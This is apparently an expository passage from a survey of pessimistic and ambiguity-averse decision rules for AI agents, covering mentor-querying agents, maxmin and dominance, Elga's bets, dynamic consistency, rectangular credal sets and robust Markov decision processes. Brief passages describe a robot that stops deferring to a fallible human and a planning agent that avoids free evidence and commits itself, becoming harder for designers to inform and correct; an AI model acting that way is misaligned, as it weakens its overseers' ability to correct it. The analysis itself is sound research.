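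The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. This also requires what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm when the algorithm's proposed action matches what the mentor did in a similar situation, and asks the mentor otherwise. As the number of steps grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's goes to 0, and so does the share of steps in which it asks.

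The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to earning reward when some errors are permanent. It compares the total reward of the agent and the mentor when both start from the same place and each follows its own path, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven counts as a failure. The agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking both still go to 0. This performance guarantee is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's, and it relies on caution in unfamiliar situations rather than on pessimism.

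The guarantee is a long way from practical use. Over T steps, with situations described by n numbers, the share of steps in which the agent asks shrinks roughly as

T^( −1 / (2n + 2) ).

Over a million steps, ignoring constants, an agent would ask in about 3% of steps when n = 1 and about 53% when n = 10. It must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is an open problem. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial offline dataset would considerably reduce the number of questions.

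Depending on a mentor also limits what the agent can achieve. Both papers use the mentor's performance as the benchmark, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a safe mentor. An earlier algorithm by Vanessa Kosoy can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, but it assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses.

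The way the mentor answers also matters. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a robot that can act, do nothing or defer to a human whose preferences it is learning. The robot always remains willing to defer to a fully rational human, but if the human makes mistakes, the robot may stop deferring unless it represents its own uncertainty about what the human wants. A person who has to choose between options they can't compare may answer differently on different days, which looks to the robot like a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer that two options are incomparable. But an agent that asked because it couldn't rank its options might then get no ranking from the human either.

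## When a pessimistic choice is dominated

A pessimistic agent that does reach a decision can still pick an option that is worse than another under every model. Maxmin prevents this when the agent compares the two options, because the one with higher expected utility under every model also has the higher lowest expected utility. But maxmin doesn't help when the options tie on lowest expected utility or when the agent never compares them.

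### Ties in the worst case

Suppose act f pays 0 under M1 and 1 under M2, while act g pays 0 under both. Act f weakly dominates g, because it is never worse and sometimes better. If the probability of M1 could be anything from 0 to 1, both acts have a lowest expected utility of 0, so a maxmin agent is indifferent between them. Admissibility is the requirement that an agent never choose a dominated act. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, therefore credits maxmin with only a weak form of admissibility.

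Offline learners can make dominated choices because a confidence set doesn't limit how probable any one model is. Suppose engineers find a version of Keep that yields 55 under M1 instead of 40, and still yields 40 under M2. If the confidence set contains both models, the old and new versions both score 40 in the worst case, and a program that breaks ties by list order might never adopt the improvement.

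One repair is to use only priors that give every model positive probability. If p is at least 0.1, the improved version has a lowest expected value of 40 + 15 × 0.1 = 41.5, and the tie disappears. This works for any closed set of such priors. The weakly dominated act has a lower expected value than the better act under the better act's worst prior, so its minimum must also be lower. However, somebody has to set a lower limit on each model's probability.

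The agent can also keep the set unchanged and break ties in a second stage. Among the acts with the highest worst case, it can take the one with the highest expected utility under some prior that gives every model positive probability. Nehring describes a tie-break that needs no extra prior, called leximin expected utility. To compare two acts, the agent ignores any extreme point of the credal set at which they have equal expected utility, then compares their minimums over the remaining extreme points. Acts f and g tie at p = 1, so the agent compares them at p = 0, where f has the higher expected utility.

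Leximin violates continuity. An act that yields −0.001 under M1 and 1 under M2 loses to g, and so does one that yields −0.000001 and 1, but f beats g. This seems a minor drawback, and exact ties are rare when payoffs are noisy estimates. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, doubts that rationality requires weak dominance. Neither repair makes the agent less pessimistic. It will still take a sure 0.001 over f, but f doesn't dominate the sure 0.001, so an objection to that choice is an objection to pessimism itself.

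### Beaten by a coin flip

A more serious problem arises when the agent could randomize but doesn't consider it. Suppose again that p could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | Payoff under M1 | Payoff under M2 | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin between Left and Right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A maxmin agent that compares only Left, Right and Safe chooses Safe. The coin flip strictly dominates Safe, although neither Left nor Right does on its own.

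No ambiguity-neutral Bayesian would take Safe either. Left has an expected payoff of p and Right has 1 − p, so at least one of them has an expected payoff of 0.5 or more. This is an instance of a general result that goes back to Wald's complete class theorem of 1947. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) uses a version from game theory. When there are finitely many states, an act is optimal under some prior exactly when no mixture of acts strictly dominates it.

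If a mixture strictly dominates an act, it has higher expected utility than the act under every prior. Under each prior, at least one component of the mixture must then also have higher expected utility than the act, so no prior makes the act best. The proof of the converse is geometric. With two models, each mixture is a point on a graph whose axes are the payoffs under M1 and M2, and the mixtures together fill a convex region. If no point in the region lies both above and to the right of the act, a straight line through the act separates the region from all points above and to the right of the act. The slope of this line gives relative probabilities for M1 and M2 that make the act best.

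A maxmin agent with mixtures on its menu will therefore never make a choice that every Bayesian would reject. The prior that supports its choice is called the least favorable prior, because it makes the best achievable expected utility as low as possible. For a closed and convex credal set C, the minimax theorem gives

max over mixtures of ( min over P in C of expected utility ) = min over P in C of ( max over mixtures of expected utility ).

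The left side is what the maxmin agent can guarantee, and the right side is what a Bayesian with the least favorable prior expects. Since they are equal, the maxmin mixture is one of that Bayesian's best choices. The prior also belongs to C, so the agent doesn't need beliefs more extreme than those it already considers.

In the example of Keep, Hedge and New, with p between 0.1 and 0.6, the best achievable expected payoff is lowest, at 40, when p is between 0.1 and 0.2. Keep is the best choice in that range, and no mixture of Hedge and New dominates it.

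Adding Reverse, which pays 0 under M1 and 90 under M2, changes this. A fair coin flip between New and Reverse has an expected payoff of 50 under M1 and 55 under M2, so it strictly dominates Keep. An agent that compares only the four single acts will still choose Keep, because the expected payoff could be as low as 36 for Reverse and 28 for New. An agent that can randomize chooses New with probability 9/17 and Reverse with probability 8/17, for an expected payoff of about 52.9 under both models. The least favorable prior is now p = 7/17, or about 0.41.

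A Bayesian with p = 0.41 would have chosen New from the original menu, where the maxmin agent chose Keep. Each of the agent's choices is therefore optimal under some prior, but no one prior accounts for all of them. Nehring's scoring-rule example shows how much the prior can change. Suppose someone pays a completely ignorant agent according to the logarithm of the probability it announced for the true answer. Its worst-case payment is highest if it spreads probability evenly over the possible answers, so the probability it announces for any one answer depends on how many are listed.

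Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that people who follow Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility theory, but always choose as if they were maximizing expected utility. This narrows the dispute over pessimistic AI agents, because a designer who chooses one policy by its worst case, from a menu that includes every randomized policy, picks a policy that some Bayesian would also have picked. The designer has in effect used the payoffs to choose a prior, and critics can reasonably object that a prior should depend on evidence instead.

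### Does the coin remove the ambiguity?

The coin argument comes from Raiffa. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested a version of it with two urns. The first holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the second holds 100 green or yellow balls in unknown proportions. A bet on white wins 49% of the time. Flipping a coin to decide between green and yellow wins 50% of the time whatever the second urn contains, so it strictly dominates the bet on white.

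An ambiguity-averse agent might answer that the coin only chooses which ambiguous bet it will hold. If the coin lands first and shows heads, the agent holds a bet on green, which might have no chance of winning. If it shows tails, the bet on yellow might have no chance either. An agent that takes the worst case after each result and averages the two values the coin at

½ × min P(green) + ½ × min P(yellow) = 0.

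If nature settles the color first, the coin matches it half the time whichever color it is, and the value is

min [ ½ × P(green) + ½ × P(yellow) ] = ½.

The difference comes from letting the urn's contents depend on the coin. The value is 0 only if the urn has no green balls after heads and no yellow balls after tails. This dependence makes sense against an opponent who fills the urn after seeing the coin, but not when the environment is unknown but fixed, such as a patient's response to a drug. Offline learning usually involves a fixed environment of this kind.

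The agent must also act on the result. Once the coin shows heads, a maxmin agent would rather bet on white, or flip again, than bet on green. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that such an agent could keep flipping and end up betting on white anyway. This is easier to prevent in software than in people, because designers can build the random choice into the policy so that the agent doesn't reconsider it.

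In their experiment, each subject made one choice. Some were offered the coin as a fourth option, which the experimenters would toss after drawing the balls. Some subjects in each group first watched two short videos, one explaining the coin argument and the other pointing out that the odds are unknown after either result. When the coin was an option, 37% of subjects chose white without the videos and 23% after both. When it wasn't, 45% chose white without the videos and 58% after both. Neither change was clearly larger than chance would produce. The gap between 23% and 58% was, but the researchers decided to test for it only after seeing the data. They suggest that people accept dominance when it is pointed out but still find ambiguity aversion reasonable when they can't commit to a coin.

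### Two bets that are safe together

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives an example without a coin. An agent that cares only about money learns that someone will offer it two bets on the same proposition H, one immediately after the other. It will learn nothing about H between the two offers. Its evidence limits the probability of H to between 0.1 and 0.8.

| Choice | H true | H false | Expected value | Range |
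|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25P(H) | −5 to 12.5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | 25P(H) − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maxmin agent that judges each bet alone refuses both and gives up a certain gain of 5. An agent with a single probability for H always accepts at least one, because it accepts Bet A if that probability is below 0.6 and Bet B if that probability is above 0.4. Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent must accept at least one bet, and therefore must have precise probabilities.

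An obvious solution is to apply maxmin to whole policies. The lowest expected value is 5 for taking both bets, −5 for taking only A, −7.5 for taking only B and 0 for taking neither, so maxmin selects both bets. This requires no change to the credal set.

An agent that looks ahead can reach the same result one step at a time. After accepting A, it would also accept B, because holding both guarantees 5 while holding only A could be worth −5. After refusing A, it would refuse B. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so the agent accepts both. The original paper listed maxmin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both, but Elga (2012) withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Sahlin and Weirich also defend maxmin against the argument in *Unsharp sharpness*. Chandler proves that a maxmin agent will accept at least one of the bets,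 whatever its interval for H, if it knows its own beliefs, remembers its choices and expects to choose rationally later.

Looking ahead also avoids an objection that Elga raises against other repairs. Suppose Sally planned to make up for refusing Bet A by accepting Bet B, and has now refused A. She cares only about money, and B has the same consequences as if nobody had offered her A, so it is hard to see why the plan should bind her. A maxmin agent that looks ahead doesn't need such a plan, because it avoids the loss by accepting A and then B, which removes its exposure to H. If it had refused A, it would treat B as it would treat B alone.

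The agent does need to know which bets are coming. If Bet B will follow with a known probability r, the plan of accepting A, and then B if it arrives, has a lowest expected value of 10r − 5, so the agent will accept A only if r is above 1/2. An agent that did not expect B could refuse both bets without foreseeing any loss.

Rules that permit several options do worse than maxmin here. Under E-admissibility, the agent may refuse A because refusing is best if P(H) = 0.8, then refuse B because refusing is best if P(H) = 0.1. Looking ahead doesn't prevent this, because the rule lets the agent rely on a different probability each time. Elga reports that Levi accepted this consequence.

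One can also deny that refusing both bets is irrational. *Combining Bets* (2008) suggests that an agent may be free to reject each bet but not the pair. Chandler explains that ordinary strict dominance doesn't settle the matter because the agent never chooses between "both" and "neither". It can only accept or refuse the bet in front of it. This is a fair defense of an agent that can't control its later choices, but a weaker defense of its designer, who chooses a policy and so can choose between "both" and "neither".

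Galeazzi and Rich (2025), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, distinguish being open to a sure loss from actually losing. In their simulations, agents with sets of probabilities did better in games against others than in single-agent problems, and could far outperform expected-utility agents when the games rewarded coordination. A weakness may therefore do no harm if nobody exploits it. But bets like Elga's require only two decisions that depend on the same unknown fact in opposite ways, not a clever opponent, and an agent that makes thousands of decisions will probably face many such pairs.

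### One worst case or many

Let Jᵢ(m) be the payoff from decision i under model m. For any set of models,

min over m of Σ Jᵢ(m) ≥ Σ ( min over m of Jᵢ(m) ).

The left side takes one worst case for the whole policy, and the right side takes a separate worst case for each decision. For Elga's bets, using the lowest expected values, the left side is 5 and the right side is −12.5.

The two sides are equal when a single model is the worst for every decision. The box-shaped confidence sets behind the LCB rule meet this condition, so judging the arms separately loses nothing. But no single probability of H is worst for both of Elga's bets. Refusing both would be reasonable if H could be likely when the agent considers A and unlikely when it considers B. Taking the worst case separately for each decision is therefore equivalent to adding models that the agent knows are false.

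Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent work at the same time, half facing Bet A and half facing Bet B on the same H. If each copy judges its bet by its own worst case, they all refuse and earn nothing. If they all accept, they earn 2,500 for certain. Looking ahead doesn't help, because no copy faces a second bet. The policy has to cover all the copies and account for how many face each bet. If 700 copies faced A and 300 faced B, accepting every bet could lose 500. Under the best worst-case policy, every copy facing B would accept, as would three in seven of those facing A, and together they would earn 1,500 whether or not H is true.

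Greinecker and Kuzmics analyze a similar problem for a trader. An asset is worth either −1 or 1, and the trader's probability that it is worth 1 ranges from 1/4 to 3/4, so the asset's expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5. The trader can buy or sell one unit. A maxmin trader that waits to see the price will buy at −0.5 or below, sell at 0.5 or above, and do nothing in between. Now suppose the trader places an order in advance to buy at any price below 0 and sell at any price above 0. If prices are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and carry no information about the asset, the trader makes additional purchases at an average price of −0.25 and equally many additional sales at an average price of 0.25. It therefore earns 0.125 more on average than it would by waiting, whichever value the asset has.

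The unpredictable price serves the same purpose as Raiffa's coin. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove, under fairly general conditions, that if no Bayesian would place a given order, another order that involves no randomizing strictly dominates it. But they also consider a trader who thinks the asset's value could depend on the price in any way. This trader may reasonably stay out of the market, because a Bayesian who believed that each price equals the asset's expected value would have no reason to trade either.

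Copies of an optimistic agent can also make choices that are certain to leave them worse off on average. In Nehring's version of Pascal's wager, a secular life has a payoff of −10 if some god exists and 0 if none does. Following a particular faith gives 9 if its own god exists, −11 if another god does and −1 if none does. An agent using the α-maxmin rule with a weight below 0.9 on the worst case prefers any one faith to a secular life. But if 25 copies of this agent each follow a different faith, they average −10.2 if one of the 25 gods exists and −1 if no god does, compared with −10 and 0 if they had all stayed secular.

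The same distinction separates pessimistic value iteration, which penalizes each step, from version-space methods, which penalize the policy as a whole. Suppose a policy collects an unknown reward a, between 0 and 1, in one state and 1 − a in the next. Its total is 1 under every model. A learner that takes the worst case at each step scores it at 0 and prefers a policy with a known total of 0.5. This caution is appropriate if the learner has no basis for linking the two rewards, but if its models contain the link, it has chosen a strictly dominated policy.

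Finding one worst case for a whole policy is usually computationally harder, and it requires the designer to anticipate which decisions depend on the same unknowns. The agent must also be willing to carry out the policy later, when a new worst-case calculation may yield a different policy.

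## Whether a pessimistic plan survives new information

Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows how recalculating the worst case can overturn a plan. Suppose somebody draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins the prize. Otherwise, the agent wins only by correctly naming the ball's color, red or black. This amounts to choosing between Ellsberg's bets III (red or yellow) and IV (black or yellow), except that the agent can decide after learning whether the ball is yellow.

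A maxmin agent that considers every possible proportion starts out preferring black or yellow. To take account of the news "not yellow", it conditions each of its distributions by Bayes' rule. If black balls make up a share λ of the urn, the probability of red becomes

(1/3) / (1/3 + λ),

which is 1/3 if all 60 unknown balls are black and 1 if none of them are.

| Bet | Lowest chance beforehand | Lowest chance after "not yellow" | Chance after "yellow" |
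|---|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent therefore plans to name black, but switches to red when it hears "not yellow".

A trader could exploit this if the agent doesn't look ahead. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the agent already holds the bet on red or yellow. It will pay 0.1 to exchange this for black or yellow, because 2/3 − 0.1 is more than 1/3. If it then hears "not yellow", it will pay another 0.1 to swap black for red. It ends up with 0.8 if the ball is red, −0.2 if it is black and 0.9 if it is yellow. Keeping the original bet would have paid 1, 0 and 1, so the trades leave the agent with a strictly dominated result.

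### Two principles in conflict

Bastianello and colleagues define the two principles involved. Let f and g be acts, and let E be something the agent might learn.

- **Dynamic consistency:** after learning E, the agent finds f at least as good as g exactly when, beforehand, it would have been willing to replace g with f in the states where E is true and keep g in the others.
- **Consequentialism:** if f and g have the same outcomes in every state where E is true, the agent is indifferent between them after learning E.

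Consequentialism here means ignoring branches that did not occur, and is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. Prior-by-prior updating satisfies consequentialism because conditioning removes the excluded states from every distribution, but it violates dynamic consistency in the urn example.

A different updating rule can't preserve both principles. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) compares the choice between bets III and IV with the choice between bets I and II, where yellow pays nothing. After learning "not yellow", the agent faces the same decision with the same evidence in both cases. If it ignores the yellow branch, it must name the same color both times. But an agent that carries out the common Ellsberg choices names red when choosing between I and II, and black when choosing between III and IV. No agent can make those choices, ignore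 branches that did not occur, and stick to its plans. The argument doesn't rely on credal sets or minimums, so it applies to every decision rule that produces the Ellsberg pattern.

An ambiguity-neutral Bayesian satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism but cannot make the Ellsberg choices. People seem to face the same trade-off. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues had subjects choose before and after a signal in a version of the three-color urn (*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, 2020). Most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both principles, while most ambiguity-averse subjects violated at least one.

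### Paying to avoid free evidence

News can also make an agent's probabilities less precise. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analyzed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of heads, q, is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, then reports only whether the two results match. They match half the time whatever q is, because the first coin is fair. Given a match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is

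0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q.

If the results differ, the probability is 1 − q. Either report therefore turns a precise probability of 1/2 into a range from 0.1 to 0.9.

The agent now chooses between a sure 40 and a bet that pays 100 if the fair coin landed heads. Without a report, the bet is worth 50 and a maxmin agent takes it. After either report, the bet's lowest expected value is 10, so the agent takes the 40. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 10 not to hear the report. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld examined this kind of aversion to evidence in 2008. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele revisited the conflict in 2016 between allowing imprecise beliefs and holding that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence.

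A Bayesian never has this problem, because it can always ignore the report and values that option the same before and after hearing it. With q = 0.8, a Bayesian would take the bet after a match and the 40 otherwise, for an average of 60, which makes the report worth 10 to it.

The maxmin agent could also plan to ignore the report and take the bet in both cases, which has an expected value of 50 for every q. But it won't follow that plan once it hears the report, because it then assumes that q is 0.1 if the coins match and 0.9 if they differ, although no single coin fits both assumptions. This is the same mistake as taking a separate worst case for each of Elga's bets. An agent that controls its own sensors or diagnostic tests could therefore have a reason not to use them.

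Theorists have proposed three main remedies, which lead to different behavior in the urn.

| Remedy | Planned color | Color named after "not yellow" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the credal set rectangular | Red | Red | The agent disregards a known 2/3 chance |
| Plan around later choices | Red, unless it can commit to black | Red, unless it has committed | The agent may pay for commitment or refuse evidence |
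| Let the update depend on the plan | Black | Black | The choice depends on what yellow would have paid |

### Rectangular sets

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) kept both principles by restricting the credal set. They proved that an agent satisfying suitable maxmin axioms at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its credal set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior.

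To test whether a set is rectangular, take the probability of E from one member P₀, the forecast given E from another member P₁, and the forecast given "not E" from a third member P₂. Combine them into

Q = P₀(E) × P₁(· | E) + P₀(not E) × P₂(· | not E).

The set is rectangular if it contains every such Q. The agent can then find the worst case after each piece of news separately without leaving the set, so working backward from the end gives the same answer as evaluating the whole plan at once. Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will learn and when. The same set may be rectangular if the agent first learns whether the ball is red, but not if it first learns whether the ball is yellow.

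The urn's credal set is not rectangular with respect to learning whether the ball is yellow. Because red always has probability 1/3, the probability of yellow determines the probability of red given "not yellow". Bastianello and colleagues calculate the rectangular hull, which is the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. Let t be the probability of "not yellow" and p the probability of red given "not yellow". The hull allows every combination of t and p in which each is between 1/3 and 1.

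| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance in the original set | Lowest chance in the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | tp | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − t(1 − p) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 1 − tp | 2/3 | 0 |

The agent now prefers red or yellow to black or yellow both before and after the news, so it no longer changes its mind. But the 0 for black or yellow comes from t = p = 1, which would mean that every ball is red, although the agent knows that exactly 30 of the 90 are. It has become consistent by discarding the known 2/3 chance that the ball is black or yellow.

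The hull also makes the agent prefer a bet on red alone to a bet on black or yellow, because 1/9 is more than 0. The agent would therefore take a known 1/3 chance of winning over a known 2/3 chance. Bastianello and colleagues accept this result and say it reflects the ambiguity that the news will bring. They contrast their view with that of Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who find dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity can't affect. Avoiding a later change of mind doesn't seem a good enough reason to choose the worse of two known chances.

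The same thing happens with less ambiguity, when Epstein and Schneider let the share of black balls range only from 1/6 to 1/2. The hull then lowers the worst-case probability of black or yellow from 2/3 to 4/9, which is below the 1/2 for red or yellow. They conclude that dynamic consistency may be problematic in some settings. They also distinguish the probability laws that an agent thinks possible from the set of priors that represents its preferences, because only the set of priors reflects its reasoning by backward induction. This answers the objection that the agent must believe the urn might contain only red balls, but the agent still makes the same choices as one that does believe this.

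Rectangular sets are more natural when something new is unknown at every step. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a quantity moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of moving up could be anywhere from, say, 0.4 to 0.6 each time, whatever it was before. If the chance is unknown but fixed, a rectangular set makes the agent too cautious. An agent that alternates between betting on "up" and "down" for 100 steps wins 50 bets on average under any fixed chance, but its worst-case average under the rectangular set is 40.

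Changing the decision rule doesn't remove the need for such a condition. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds a similar one for the smooth rule. Marinacci and colleagues derive a general version, which they call generalized rectangularity. It requires that a plan have the same value whether it is assessed all at once or by working backward one step at a time. Under expected utility, this is the law of iterated expectations. A theory by Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) keeps backward induction and consequentialism, but its agents may care about when they learn something, even if the information doesn't change what they can do.

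### Robust Markov decision processes

Robust Markov decision processes apply maxmin to a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities, and most work on them assumes rectangularity from the start. In the sa-rectangular version, the worst case for each combination of state and action is independent of all the others. The best worst-case values then satisfy the robust Bellman equation

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

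An algorithm can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) describes a similar equation as a game in which the agent chooses an action, and "nature" sees it and then picks the transition probabilities.

An s-rectangular set keeps the states independent but allows links between the actions available in one state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. One action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, while another leads to the good state with probability 1 − p. Even if p could be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that flips a fair coin to choose between the actions reaches the good state half the time. An sa-rectangular set treats the two probabilities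 as separate unknowns, as if they could be set after the coin landed, so the agent's worst-case chance of reaching the good state is 0.

Rectangularity makes it possible to find a single policy that is best from every starting state. Grand-Clément calls such a policy uniformly optimal and compares it to a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which players have good plans even for parts of a game that they never reach. This is close to what dynamic consistency requires, since the agent has no reason to change its policy in any state it reaches.

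In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved that, in general, a less cautious set allows dynamic programming only if it is still s-rectangular or sa-rectangular. The Bellman equation minimizes separately for each state, which gives the right worst-case value only if one model in the set achieves all these minimums at once. Only rectangular sets ensure this for every possible reward function.

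Some other sets work when rewards don't depend on the next state. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that a designer can then replace the set with a rectangular one that gives every policy the same worst-case value, so the original set is no less pessimistic. With no restriction on the set, even finding the worst case of a single policy can be NP-hard, and the best policy may have to depend on the history. The theorem doesn't rule out approximations or algorithms that exploit special structure.

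A less obvious drawback of rectangularity is that it can leave an agent that evaluates policies by their worst case with nothing to gain from learning which model is true. If an s-rectangular set is compact and convex, some policy that depends only on the current state has as good a worst case as any policy with memory. In the example with the good and bad states, memory can't improve the worst case because p might be exactly 1/2, and then no policy reaches the good state more than half the time. Such an agent can gain from learning only if the designer lets its set shrink as evidence comes in.

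In offline learning, the penalties in pessimistic value iteration are the rectangular case, because they take a separate worst case for each state and action. Methods that take one worst case for the whole policy are less cautious, but an agent that replans partway through may abandon the policy they recommend. Suppose an agent follows the earlier policy, which collects an unknown reward a and then 1 − a, but sees neither reward until the end. At the second step, it could take a sure 0.3 instead of 1 − a. Before the first step, switching looks worse, because it guarantees a total of only 0.3, while keeping to the policy guarantees 1. After the first step, an agent that considers only the remaining reward will switch, because 1 − a could be 0. A system that computes its policy once and then follows it avoids this reversal.

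### Planning around later choices

An agent can also plan around the fact that it will change its mind. Robert Strotz introduced this approach, called consistent planning, in 1955–56. The agent works backward from the end, predicts what it will choose at each later point, and picks the best plan it will actually carry out.

In the urn example, a consistent planner knows that it will name red if it hears "not yellow". Waiting for the news is therefore worth 1/3 of the prize, while committing to black now is worth 2/3, so the planner will pay up to 1/3 of the prize to commit. It also avoids the trader's trap, because it foresees that exchanging its bet would lead to a second exchange and a lowest expected payoff of about 0.13. It therefore keeps the original bet, which is worth at least 1/3.

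Theorists usually describe consistent planning as a game between several selves of one person. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, shows that certain assumptions about a single agent's preferences over decision trees fully characterize consistent planning. A decision tree lists what the agent can choose and learn at each stage, so a willingness to pay for commitment can be expressed as a preference for a tree with fewer later choices.

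This remedy doesn't change the credal set, so the agent still knows that red has a probability of 1/3. But it doesn't remove the aversion to evidence, which a consistent planner will act on deliberately. An agent that limits its own later choices or avoids new information may also be harder for its designers to keep informed and to correct.

### Updates that depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff instead give up consequentialism. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, selected so that its original plan remains the best of those still open to it. If it planned to take a bet that pays on black or yellow and then hears "not yellow", it can keep only the distributions in which black is at least as probable as red. The probability of black then ranges from 1/2 to 2/3, and the agent still bets on black. If yellow would have paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet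 on red, and it would keep the distributions in which red is at least as probable as black.

The same updated beliefs won't always let the agent stick to its plan in both problems. Hanany and Klibanoff add a hedge that pays the same amount for red and black. To stick to its plan, the agent must then think red somewhat more probable than black in one problem and somewhat less probable in the other, so its beliefs about the ball have to depend on a prize it can no longer win.

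They also show that little consistency is possible beyond preserving the best plan, as their rules do. Variations on the urn example rule out three stronger requirements: that the agent keep its ranking of all the available plans that agree outside E, that the chosen plan stay ahead of options that were never available, and that a strict preference for the chosen plan never weaken to indifference. This may not matter much, because an agent changes its behavior only if it abandons the plan it chose.

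*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the idea beyond maxmin, giving similar rules for smooth preferences, variational preferences and minimax regret. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for the maxmin case. Hansen and Sargent's robust control model, as Epstein and Schneider describe it, also adjusts the agent's set after each observation so that the agent's original optimal plan remains optimal. The infra-Bayesian update, from a more recent theory of worst-case learning, likewise keeps track of what the plan would have earned in branches that did not occur.

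A plan-dependent update adds little for an agent that only has to carry out a fixed policy, since the policy already specifies what to do. The update is more useful for explaining why the agent should not reconsider. That explanation faces Elga's objection about Sally, who had planned to accept one bet to make up for refusing another. Here, two agents with the same evidence and the same options will name different colors because of what would have happened if the ball had been yellow.

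### Agents that reselect their models

Prior-by-prior updating also suffers from belief inertia, which makes it tempting to drop or discount models as evidence arrives. In an example from Halpern and Leung, each distribution treats a coin's flips as independent, with a fixed chance of heads between 0.25 and 0.75, so no number of flips changes the set of predictions.

To fix this, they give each distribution a weight, multiply it by the probability the distribution gave to the evidence, and rescale the weights so that the highest is 1. After 60 heads in 100 flips, a 0.6 chance of heads has a weight of 1, a 0.5 chance about 0.13, and a 0.25 chance practically 0. The agent then multiplies the expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, so implausible distributions matter less.

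Cohen and Hutter's agent reselects its set of most probable models at each step, which makes it dynamically inconsistent in general. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.93 to M1 and 0.07 to M2, with β = 0.9, and will choose between Keep and New after receiving a signal. Before the signal, its set contains only M1, so it plans to choose New whatever the signal is. If the signal it receives is three times as likely under M2, the probability of M1 falls to about 0.82 and M2 enters the set. New would yield 20 under M2, so the agent now chooses Keep.

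The reverse can happen too. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.85 for M1 has both models in its set and plans to choose Keep. A signal twice as likely under M1 raises that probability to about 0.92, M2 drops out of the set, and the agent chooses New. This is sensible learning, but the agent didn't allow for it when planning, so it will have undervalued the signal.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events still holds despite this inconsistency, because the proof depends only on which models are in the agent's set at each step, not on whether the agent later carries out the rest of its plan. The inconsistency is more likely to reduce the agent's reward, by making it reject tests it should accept or prepare for choices it won't make.

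### Regret and lost opportunities

A regret-minimizing agent can change its plan without learning anything. In the running example, minimax regret selected Hedge over New when Reverse was available. Suppose the agent plans to use Hedge, and its first step makes Reverse impossible. If it now calculates regret against only Keep, Hedge and New, it switches to New, the option it would have chosen if Reverse had never been available.

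Halpern and Leung suggest that procrastination can arise in this way. A student plans to start studying tomorrow, but by then some plans are no longer possible, and comparing only the remaining ones favors putting it off again. They prove that an agent that receives no new information won't reverse its preferences if it keeps forgone opportunities in the menu. In the example, the agent would go on comparing Hedge and New with Reverse and would stay with Hedge. Caring about options that no longer exist keeps the agent to its plan here, although a strict consequentialist would call it irrational.

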